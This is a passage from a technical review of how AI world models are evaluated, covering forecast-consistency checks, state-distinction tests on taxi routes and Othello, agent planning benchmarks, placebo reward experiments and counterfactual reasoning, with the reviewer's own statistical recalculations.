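| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Event and negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

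For comparison, error rates on MMLU, a popular benchmark with an answer key, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. By this measure, consistency was only a slightly better guide to Brier scores than MMLU was. A second consistency measure, which counts how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from a consistent one, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

The conditional rules may work well because they are hard to satisfy by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules, including negation and rewording. That forecaster breaks the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three rules this forecaster breaks are the three that correlate most strongly with accuracy. The pattern is less clear on the platform questions.

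The correlations come from a small group of AI forecasters, all now old. They also partly reflect general ability, because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Inconsistency was still common. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the platform questions.

### Consistent and wrong

A model's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If the true chance that the branch goes bankrupt is 5%, a forecaster who gives 95% for bankruptcy and 5% for survival breaks no rule of probability. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.86, against 0.05 for the correct forecast. The rules exclude only forecasts that could not be right in any possible world.

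Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate, either. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the consistent ones that the bettor would choose. The new forecasts did better on the rules used to correct them, but not reliably on other rules or in accuracy. In the arithmetic above, for example, lowering the branch's probability of making a profit from 50% to 45% makes that forecast worse if the branch does make a profit. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the total across both forecasts, and the other forecast improves by enough to make up for the loss.

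Training a model to pass these checks may therefore weaken their link with accuracy. For models not trained this way, the checks are most useful when outcomes are years away. The researchers also released 3,000 sets of linked questions about events up to 2028, and evaluators can score a model's answers for consistency today.

### Different routes to the same corner

Evaluators can apply the same idea to sequences of moves. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes have the same streets ahead of them, so a model that predicts legal turns should allow the same continuations for both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two such tests for deterministic finite automata, systems with a finite number of states where each legal move leads to exactly one next state.

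In the compression test, the evaluator gives the model two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether it allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different states, and the evaluator checks whether the model recognizes continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory guarantees that such continuations exist if the automaton has no redundant states.

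Checking only whether the next move is legal can give a high score to a model that has no information about the state of the game. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and a move is legal if the column has room. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the grid, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. To tell two positions apart, the evaluator may need a sequence of moves long enough to fill a column.

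Vafa and colleagues tried the tests on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi trips into lists of directions, each starting with the origin and destination. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. The models had 89 million to 1.5 billion parameters and no other training. The model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips.

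The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. In the table, the distinction score is the share of distinguishing continuations that the model recognised.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Trips completed, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
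| Shortest | almost 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | almost 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Trips in the shortest-route training data average about 40 steps, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step puts at least one detour into roughly a third of trips. The first model's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that it failed on almost every trip with a detour. Testing it only on ordinary trips, where it was nearly perfect, would not have revealed this.

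The researchers reconstructed the map implied by a model's directions, using 6,400 of its routes. Their software used real streets wherever it could and invented a street only when it could not otherwise follow the directions. The map from the random-walk model included streets in physically impossible directions and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

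The incoherent map is a poor guide to how well a model handles detours. It comes from the random-walk model, which handled detours easily even when they replaced half of its turns. The distinction scores match the detour results much better.

The compression test is also very strict. A pair of histories fails if any turn in 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after one history but not the other. If each continuation had 40 turns and errors were independent, a model that treated 99.94% of turns the same after both histories would still fail on about half the pairs. The random-walk model's score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of its map is wrong.

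Results from the board game Othello support using the two tests. A model trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, while one trained on random legal games scored 98%, although the two did about equally well on simpler tests. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the first model completed 5% of games legally and the second 97%. Good players avoid most possible positions, so their games contain little information about what to do in those positions.

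### From orbits to gravity

Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be. Newton's laws also explain why it moves that way, and they apply to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would progress from predictions like Kepler's to laws like Newton's. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

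The new task was to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on examples of forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses and distances led to Newton's law in all five samples.

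Missing information doesn't fully explain the failure. The model could not have worked out a planet's mass from the positions, because the mass barely affects the planet's own orbit. But the training examples included two true forces from each test orbit, and one is enough to calculate the rest because the masses stay the same along an orbit.

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also used a more general method, the inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another. The researchers invented a small task whose answers depended only on the true state of the system, and trained a copy of the model on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 invented tasks and checked whether cases in similar states tended to get similar answers. They didn't mark answers beyond the training examples right or wrong, because many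 rules would fit so few examples. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

Models trained on Othello also did poorly on the probe, although their moves were nearly always legal. They seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When one model had to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right.

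The paper's own figures don't support its claim that models with better probe scores transfer better to new tasks. For a task about which colour holds more edge squares, the paper reports only the absolute value of the correlation between probe scores and accuracy, 0.96. Recalculating it from the published scores gives −0.96, so models with better probe scores did worse. One untrained network accounts for much of this correlation, but it is still negative without that network.

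What the models learned from predicting moves was incomplete, but much of it transferred to new tasks. All five kinds of network did better on all three new Othello tasks than untrained versions did. For example, the transformer was 96% accurate at judging which colour had more pieces, compared with 75% for its untrained version.

### Tests on larger models

The taxi, Othello and orbit models are small and each trained on one kind of data, so they are weak evidence about general language models, whose training data includes a great deal of text about streets and physics. Both papers include limited tests of larger models.

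In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues settled who sat where. The researchers then gave it pairs of differently worded clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether each of five statements was consistent with the clues. GPT-4 gave the same five answers for both wordings in only 21% of cases. The best score, from Qwen 1.5 110B, was 53%.

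In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force on it at ten of them. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the ten numbers were forces. The models had to predict the missing numbers, and most of their predictions were poor. The task is easy for anyone who thinks of Newton's law of gravitation. In the sample prompt, multiplying either of the first two known numbers by the planet's squared distance from the sun at that time gives 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other time gives the missing number.

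All three models could presumably have stated the law if asked, so this looks like another gap between answering and acting. But the experiment covered only five solar systems, and writing out hundreds of numbers is an awkward way to show knowledge of physics. Newer models might do much better, especially if they can run code.

An evaluator can adapt the compression and distinction tests to advice without an answer key. If the evaluator describes the shop twice, changing only the wording and the order of the facts, the recommendation should stay the same. If the evaluator then doubles the rent in the description, at least the profit forecast should change. The evaluator still has to judge which descriptions are equivalent and which changes matter, because there is no list of a real town's possible states.

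### Exploring first, with no goal

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a procedure for testing what an agent learns about an environment before it knows exactly how it will use that knowledge. The agent first explores an unfamiliar environment for as long as it likes, with no reward and the option to reset at any time. It knows what type of test will follow but not the details. It then gets a scored task in an environment derived from the first, sometimes with different rules. The evaluator scores only what the agent does, so the procedure works for people and for any kind of AI system.

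AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small worlds made of coloured grid cells. Some resemble board games, and others imitate processes such as plant growth. Each world has one task of each type, 129 in total.

| Task type | What the agent has to do | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watch a partly hidden sequence and choose the missing part of the last frame from six options | 44.2% |
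| Planning | Act so that part of the grid matches a target pattern | 55.8% |
| Change detection | Notice that a rule has changed and report when it happened | 19.8% |
| All tasks | | 39.9% |

The overall human baseline is 90.2%, and OpenAI's older o3 scored 27.5%. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, so the gap may now be smaller.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each task. Because some participants made little effort, the researchers used the 80th percentile of these attempts as the human score. On tasks marked only right or wrong, the human score is therefore perfect whenever about five of the 20 attempts succeed. If everyone guessed at random among the six options in the prediction tasks, the human score would still be perfect on about 23% of them. The models had only one attempt at each task, so the comparison is with a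 good human attempt, and the gap between a model and a typical person is probably smaller than the reported one.

Some of the planning tasks can also be solved with little understanding. A program that acts at random reaches the goal within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time, averaged over the 43 worlds. It always succeeds in nine of them.

Poor exploration accounts for part of the models' difficulty. While exploring, people triggered an average of 92.5% of a world's rules at least once, compared with 82.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 78.4% for o3. Each of these models tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, with correlations of about 0.4. But the models triggered most of the rules and still failed most of the tasks, so their bigger problem was probably drawing the right conclusions from what they observed.

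Warrier and colleagues tested a program on AutumnBench that had access to the true simulator of every world, and it still scored below the human baseline on all three types of task. It used a simple planning search that looked no more than ten steps ahead. A low score on AutumnBench can therefore come from weak planning or inference as well as from a poor world model. An evaluator could separate these causes by giving an agent the true rules and measuring how much its score improves.

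## Task success: does acting on the model's predictions help?

The most direct test of whether a world model is useful is to let an agent act on its predictions and see whether the agent completes more tasks. Robotics suits this test because it's clear whether a robot has picked up a cup. But *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that only four of the 160 benchmarks it catalogued turn a model's predictions into actions and score the result. Of the others, 113 score success at tasks and 43 score predictions or generated video that no agent acts on.

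They also count 11 benchmarks that compare a world-model policy, which predicts before it acts, with a direct policy, which goes straight from camera images to movements. Even that count is probably too high, because their definition requires running both kinds of policy under the same conditions. At least five of the 11 are tests from 2019 to 2022 that they class as open-loop, which means no policy acts in them.

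### A loop of predicting and acting

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one of the four, connects video models to agents in simulated buildings and robot workspaces. Each round of the test has six steps.

1. Propose: a base policy looks at the current camera view and suggests several plans, such as turning left and then moving forward twice.
2. Simulate: software translates each plan into the input the world model accepts, which may be a text prompt, a camera path or a list of movements. The world model then generates a rollout of what the agent would see.
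3. Score: another component rates each rollout by how well it serves the goal.
4. Act: the agent carries out the best plan, or the first part of it.
5. Observe: the agent gets a new view from the environment.
6. Replan: the agent starts again from that view.

Every round starts from a real view, so errors in one rollout don't carry over into the next round's predictions. The control is the same base policy acting without a world model.

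In the active recognition task, the agent must identify an object that is partly hidden or at an awkward angle, and can move to get a better view. The base policy, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters, succeeded in 50.3% of 551 episodes. Zhang and colleagues then added Wan2.1, a video generator they had trained further on examples of actions and the views that followed. Success rose to 62.6%, and the average number of steps fell from 6.2 to 4.7. The gain in success is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

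| Task | Base policy alone | With the best further-trained world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 62.6% |
| Find the place where a photo was taken | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Explore a building and answer a question (score out of 100) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Picking the best of several world models for each row slightly inflates the results in the right-hand column. The gain with the robot arm was four extra successes in 200 episodes, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint. In the recognition task, the agent used the generated views both to decide where to go and as extra evidence about what the object was, so not all of the gain came from better planning.

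### The score belongs to a pair

In the robot-arm test, the gain from adding a world model depended heavily on the base policy. Adding a further-trained version of the video model SVD to the vision-language policy raised success from 44.5% to 46.5%, while adding it to a policy designed for robot arms raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%. An evaluator who tested only one of these policies could badly misjudge how much SVD helps. Even with SVD, the policy designed for robot arms only about matched the vision-language policy without a world model.

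One possible reason is that a world model can only help choose among the plans the policy proposes. Suppose each of three plans has an independent 24% chance of working, and the model always picks out a working plan if there is one. The agent then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. If the policy proposes the same plan three times, the chance stays at 24% however good the model is. A world model can therefore help more when the policy's plans vary a lot.

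A good world model can't always make up for a weak policy. In the recognition task, Wan2.1 raised a simple rule-based policy from 39.0% to 63.0%, matching the vision-language policy that used the same world model. But in the photo-finding task, it raised the rule-based policy from 2.1% to 22.9%, well below the vision-language policy without a world model.

Task success also depends on how the agent searches for plans, since an agent with perfect predictions can still overlook the best plan. For this reason, *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing the world model separately from the components around it.

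An agent may also fail to use an available world model. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many language-model agents tended not to consult a world model even when it would have improved their foresight, and that larger or more capable agents were less likely to consult one. Agents that did consult one often misused it, for example by simulating only one future or by overriding the simulation with their own overconfident reasoning.

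### Looks and usefulness

Attractive video is a poor guide to which world models help with a task. Zhang and colleagues rated each model's video with two automatic predictors of human preferences and found that high ratings did not reliably accompany high success in active recognition. Success was more closely related to what they call controllability, which they measure by comparing the predicted view with the real view after the same action. This is a kind of prediction accuracy, so its relation to success is less surprising than it may sound.

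The highest recognition score, 64.8%, fits this account less well because it came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes only text prompts and had no further training on actions.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how good a model's videos look with how useful the model is for robots. It averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score per model. This score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the success of robots trained on the model's videos, and 0.360 with the success of robots that used the model to plan.

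The last two correlations are much weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from only six models. The 95% confidence interval for the planning correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. Recalculating from the published scores without one model, Genie Envisioner, raises that correlation from 0.36 to 0.83. The data are therefore compatible with video quality predicting planning performance well or not at all.

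The direct policy π0.5 succeeded in 77% of attempts to adjust a bottle and 66% of attempts to click a bell. None of the six world models exceeded 20% on the bottle or 35% on the bell when used as a planner. But each world model needed another component to turn its predicted video into movements, and the test can't separate that component's errors from the world model's.

Jena and colleagues propose a fairer comparison, in which a world-model policy and a matched direct policy attempt the same tasks. They suggest reporting the difference separately for each ability, because prediction should help most when objects are hidden or a task is long. None of the four benchmarks that turn predictions into actions reports such a comparison yet.

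### When a planner searches too hard

A planner looks for the plan with the best predicted result. A plan can look good because it is good, or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose a model wrongly predicts an excellent result for 1 in 100 plans. A planner that compares 10 plans has about a 10% chance of including one of these errors, while a planner that compares 300 has a 95% chance. If the wrongly rated plan looks better than every sound plan, the planner will choose it.

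*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens with the cross-entropy method, a widely used planner. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions and keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distance from the goal. It then draws 300 new sequences resembling those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see whether further search improved it.

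In a task that requires getting through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even though the longer search kept finding plans with better predicted scores. The researchers tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them. In all 82 cases where the researchers could compare a failing plan with an earlier working one, the failing plan had the better predicted score.

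The model's predicted cost was barely better than chance at telling failed plans from working ones on the wall task, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect. Keeping actions within the range of the training data reduced the losses on that task from 52% to 37%, but made no difference in a cube-moving task, where the bad plans mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

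Checking each plan for consistency worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the action taken between two predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match. Success on the wall task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%. Much of the original difficulty with this task came from wrong position labels in the training data, and a model retrained with corrected labels reached 82%.

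In these results, the agent carried out each plan to the end without looking again. Replanning lets an agent notice that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't remove the problem. With replanning, the consistency check still raised success on the cube task from 70% to 81%.

In World-in-World, by contrast, recognition success with SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when the average number of simulations per episode rose from 3 to 11. The two findings are compatible because the agents in World-in-World chose among a few plans from a reasonable policy, while the cross-entropy planner tried 9,000 sequences and could drift towards ones unlike anything in the training data. An evaluator should therefore measure success at several amounts of search. For the same reason, asking a model to compare three leases is probably safer than asking it to find the best of 10,000 combinations of rent, prices and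 opening hours.

### A placebo test for world-model training

An agent with a world model usually also gets more information and more computing time. An evaluator can test whether the predictions themselves help by replacing them with wrong ones of the same length.

*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind on a robot system that chooses movements partly from future video frames. The frames helped only when they were in the right order. The system adjusted a bottle successfully in 66% of attempts with the true future frames, 33% with those frames shuffled, and 32% with no future frames.

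In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to language-model agents and got a very different result. Developers have begun training such agents to predict what the environment will return after an action, and the agents often get better at their tasks. Che and colleagues asked whether better predictions cause the improvement.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text-based game with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. During training, the model read a situation and an action and predicted the next observation. It received a reward of 1 or 0, and reinforcement learning made the rewarded responses more likely. The conditions differed only in the source of the reward.

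- True: the model earned the reward if its prediction was close enough in meaning to what really happened.
- Mismatched: the model earned the reward if its prediction was close enough to what happened at some other, randomly assigned step.
- Coin flip: the model earned the reward half the time, whatever it predicted.

The mismatched condition works like the placebo in a drug trial. The agent gets the same prompts, the same number of training steps and real text from the same game, but the text is the wrong answer to the prompt. The researchers had each agent attempt every task 64 times. One version of the test listed the actions allowed at each step, while the other required the agent to write a valid action without a list. Another language model judged the accuracy of each agent's predictions on 1,200 new steps.

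| Training | Accurate predictions | Single-attempt success, actions listed | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, actions listed | Single-attempt success, no list | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11.5% | 56% | 0.02% | 1% |
| True | 57% | 37.3% | 84% | 9.0% | 53% |
| Mismatched | 27% | 34.6% | 83% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Coin flip | 53% | 30.4% | 87% | 14.3% | 74% |

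When the actions were listed, training on true observations raised single-attempt success by 25.8 percentage points. Training on mismatched observations raised it by 23.1 points, 89% as much, even though it made the agent's predictions much worse than they were without training. Training on coin flips produced 73% of the gain from true observations. When the actions were not listed, the agent trained on true observations did worst of the three.

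Much of the improvement seems to come from better habits. With the actions listed, the untrained agent failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps and spent 25% of them repeating itself in loops. After any of the three kinds of training, failures fell to 14–20% of steps and loops to 2–3%. The trained agents also compared alternatives more often. For example, one agent trained on mismatched observations reasoned that the microwave wouldn't heat an apple and considered the stove, but then tried the microwave anyway, and it worked.

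The placebo agent, which had the same amount of training but made far worse predictions, improved almost as much. So when an agent acts better after learning to predict, we can't assume that its better predictions are the reason. Che and colleagues found the same pattern with a different training method, in which the agent learns from a teacher model that can see the next observation. In ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments, the agent trained on true observations predicted correctly 72% of the time, and the agent trained on mismatched observations 10%. Their single-attempt success rates were 1.7% and 1.1%, both too low for us to conclude much about skill.

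Accurate predictions may still help, given the audit's results. With the actions listed, true observations beat coin flips by 6.9 points on a single attempt. The 2.75-point gap between true and mismatched observations could be noise, because three training runs in an earlier study of the same method varied by about 2 points.

A further check makes the coin-flip result harder to interpret. The researchers shuffled the rewards for true predictions among responses to the same prompt, so that a response's reward no longer depended on its quality. With the actions listed, the share of tasks solved at least once fell from 84% to 72%. Coin-flip rewards don't depend on quality either, yet the share with them was 87%. Something other than the information in the reward must therefore affect the results, perhaps how often rewards arrive or chance differences between runs.

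The most important limit is the agent, a model with 7 billion parameters that fails to act on most of its steps and so can gain a lot from almost any practice. The best current agents rarely have that problem, so accurate content might account for more of their gains. Another limit is that the main experiments took place in text games. The researchers did use coin flips to train an agent for websites, which raised the share of 201 tasks solved at least once from 35% to 40%, but they did not compare this with training on true observations. They also cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which better knowledge of the cube's state was associated with larger gains from later training.

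The agents in this audit also learned to predict but did not have to simulate several plans before acting. The results are therefore about prediction as a form of training and don't conflict with the gains in World-in-World, where an agent compared rollouts when choosing an action.

### Practising inside the model

A world model can also be used to train policies. Jin and colleagues had robot policies learn by trial and error inside seven world models, then tested the policies in the original simulator.

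| Training | Clicking a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Plus practice in the best world model for the task | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| Plus practice in the simulator itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

The seven world models ranked similarly under three ways of calculating the reward, so the differences between them seem partly real. But the scores are inflated, because the researchers report the best result each policy reached during training, from one run per configuration. The policy trained only on demonstrations also had no trial-and-error practice. Given the audit by Che and colleagues, an obvious next step is to add a policy that practises with random rewards or in a scrambled world model.

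Evidence from real robots is limited. On a bottle-lifting task, policies trained in the two best world models completed 25% and 30% of the task's stages, compared with 10% for the policy without that training. Each physical test had only 10 to 20 trials.

Jin and colleagues also used six models to plan movements or generate training data for a real robot, and many of the success rates were zero. Performance in simulation only weakly predicted performance on the real robot. CogVideoX, one of the weaker planners in simulation, had the highest success rate, 50%, at wiping a real table.

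### Ranking policies without a robot

Testing several candidate policies on a real robot to find the best one is slow. A world model could replace the robot in these tests. The evaluator gives the model one real starting image, the policy chooses a movement, the model predicts the next camera views, and the policy uses those to choose its next movement. The policy's simulated success rate is useful if it matches its success rate on the real robot.

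*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three policies on four tasks, giving 12 policy-task pairs. Its world model predicts several camera views and the robot's joint positions. A vision-language model judged whether the imagined runs succeeded, and 200 trials on a real robot provided the true success rates.

| World model | Correlation with real success | Approximate 95% interval |
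|---|---|---|
| ProWorld | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.90 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.33 | −0.30 to 0.76 |

The intervals treat the 12 pairs as independent, but the pairs share policies and tasks, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, 0.95 is impressive, because the measured success rates are noisy. With about 17 real trials per pair, a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points, so even a perfect simulator would not match the measured rates exactly.

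A high correlation can hide a consistent error. In ProWorld, the line that best fits the results is

imagined success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

with both rates in percentage points. A policy that never works in reality would appear to succeed about 10% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time would appear to succeed 27% of the time. Video models tend to make failed actions look successful, so Wang and colleagues added simulated failures to the training data. The correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.95, but the constant in the formula fell from 18.4 to 10.5. Someone who needs to decide whether a policy is safe enough to use should care more about the second change.

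The correlation also mixes differences between tasks with differences between policies. If some tasks are easier than others for every policy, a world model that captures only task difficulty can get a high correlation without helping a developer choose a policy. That choice depends on how the policies rank within each task, and three policies per task are very few for checking a ranking.

A wide range of policies can also raise the correlation, just as a wide range of models does in question-answering tests. Shang and colleagues compared five versions of one policy, trained on 10% to 100% of the data, and found that Ctrl-World's results correlated strongly with those of a conventional simulator. In the ProWorld test, Ctrl-World's correlation with real success was only 0.33.

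The method still requires a robot. The ProWorld team first trained the model further on real recordings of the same robot and tasks, and they needed real success rates to check whether the method worked. It could save the most time for a developer who repeatedly tests new policies on the same tasks, if the correlation holds for policies not yet tried on the robot.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

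An intermediate design scores decisions without running a full loop. In Reka's *WorldModelGym*, the world model gets a short history of observations and five action sequences, four that look alike and one random. It predicts the total reward of each, and a fixed rule picks the sequence with the highest prediction. The evaluators have already run all five in the real environment (a game or a simulator), so they know the total reward each one earned.

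The main measure is normalised regret:

(best reward − reward of the chosen sequence) / (best reward − reward of the random sequence)

In one example, a robot arm has to press a button, and the five sequences earn rewards of 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. Choosing the best sequence gives a regret of 0, and choosing the random sequence, which earns 33, gives 1. Choosing the second-best gives (620 − 272)/(620 − 33), or 0.59. A model that picked blindly among the five would average 0.58, so a score well below 1 can still mean the model has learned nothing useful. Reka also reports how far the predicted rewards are from the real ones, which helps distinguish accurate predictions from lucky choices.

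Every world model is tested on the same candidate action sequences, so a base policy can't raise or lower its score, and no planner can search thousands of plans for ones that exploit the model's errors. For the same reason, the test can't show how well the model would perform under such a search. The agent also can't react partway through a sequence, and Reka acknowledges that the test doesn't capture long runs in which it would.

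The test requires resetting the environment to run all five sequences from the same starting point. A simulator allows that, but a shop owner can't open the second branch, note the profit, and then go back and try waiting.

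## Counterfactual checks: what would have happened otherwise

Suppose a shop owner is deciding whether to open a second branch. The effect of opening is next year's profit if the owner opens the branch minus the profit if the owner waits, but the accounts will show only one of those two numbers. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. An evaluator can score a forecast of the profit that followed the owner's decision, but has no observed value to compare with a forecast of the difference the decision made. Good advice depends on that difference, so a model can forecast profit as accurately as its information allows and still be badly wrong about whether the owner should open the branch.

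### A perfect record and bad advice

Suppose a hospital has records for 200 patients, 100 with a severe form of an illness and 100 with a mild form. Doctors treated 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

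Treatment raises the recovery rate in both groups, but treated patients recovered less often overall because doctors mostly treated the people who were worse off to begin with.

Now take a model whose inputs include whether a patient was treated but not how ill the patient was. Its best forecasts of recovery, as measured by expected Brier score, are 58% for treated patients and 70% for untreated ones, and both are perfectly calibrated. A doctor who chose the option with the higher forecast would treat no one, and 55% of patients would recover. Treating everyone would raise that to 70%.

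The difference between observing and intervening comes down to which mix of patients goes into the average:

P(recover | treated) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

P(recover | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

A doctor's decision to treat someone is evidence that the person is severely ill, so the first line uses the mix of severity among treated patients. If the doctor treats everyone, treatment is no longer evidence of severity, so the second line uses the mix across the whole hospital.

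Scoring against the records even favours the forecaster who gives worse advice. A forecaster who gives the right numbers for the doctor's decision, 70% with treatment and 55% without, has an expected Brier score of 0.245 on these records. The forecaster whose numbers lead to treating no one gets a better score, 0.227.

Giving the model each patient's severity solves the problem here, but this kind of correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may notice that a patient looks frail and never write it down, and owners who open second branches may have savings that don't appear in the shop's accounts. No one can prove from the records alone that they are complete in this way.

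### Replaying the same moment

An evaluator using a simulator can avoid Holland's problem by running different actions from the same starting point, as in WorldModelGym. These replays test the predictions behind an agent's choices, whereas tests of task success measure only whether the choices worked. Three studies from autumn 2026 based measures on this idea.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, started with recorded sequences of robot movements that complete a task. They altered each sequence from some moment onward, for example by weakening the grip, tilting the wrist or letting go too early, and ran it to see whether it still succeeded. In one group of simulated tasks, 484 altered sequences failed and 1,196 succeeded.

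The main model Xu and colleagues tested, Cosmos Policy, gives each sequence a value that should be higher when the robot is going to succeed. They treated a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They compared a version given extra training on the standard data with one whose extra training also included altered sequences and their true outcomes.

| Tasks | Extra training | Failing sequences predicted to succeed | Successful sequences predicted to succeed |
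|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Standard data | 80% | 69% |
| LIBERO-Goal | Standard data and altered sequences | 30% | 62% |
| LIBERO-10 | Standard data | 3% | 1% |
| LIBERO-10 | Standard data and altered sequences | 3% | 1% |

On the first group of tasks, the model with standard training predicted success slightly more often for sequences that failed than for those that worked. On the second group, it predicted failure for almost every sequence, so someone who tested it only on failing sequences from that group would have found it nearly perfect. An evaluator therefore needs results for both sequences that worked and sequences that failed, and comparing them matters more than either result alone.

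The 80% figure may not hold for other sets of failures. Most of the test sequences came from demonstrations that were also in the standard training data. On the 53 failures from demonstrations outside that data, the model with standard training predicted success only 28% of the time, although these failures came from just three demonstrations. The 30% figure is the best of four training runs, which averaged 38%.

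Xu and colleagues give a simple proof of why ordinary training can leave a model indifferent to actions. Suppose the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation x. Then for any predictor f(x, a) that takes the action into account, there is another,

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

that ignores the action and fits the data exactly as well. If doctors treated every severe patient and no mild ones, a model could predict every recovery rate from severity alone and contain no information about what the treatment does. The proof doesn't say that a trained model will end up like this, only that nothing in such data prevents it.

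Altered sequences provide the missing comparison. After training on 140 altered sequences that failed, the average values for successful and failing sequences differed by 0.124. After training on 140 failures from the robot's own attempts, they differed by only 0.014. However, the test used the same kinds of alteration as the first training set, which gave that set an advantage.

The researchers also replayed sequences on a physical robot arm, where nobody can restore the starting state exactly. The arm had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. An automatic measure checked whether the predicted final image was closer to a recording of success or of failure. With standard training, 27 of 30 predictions for failing sequences were closer to success, and training on altered sequences cut this to 10. Three people judged the predictions for half of these sequences and classed fewer of them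 as successes than the measure did. For one model with standard training, they classed 8 of 15 predictions as successes, compared with 13 under the automatic measure.

### How sensitive is the model to a nudge?

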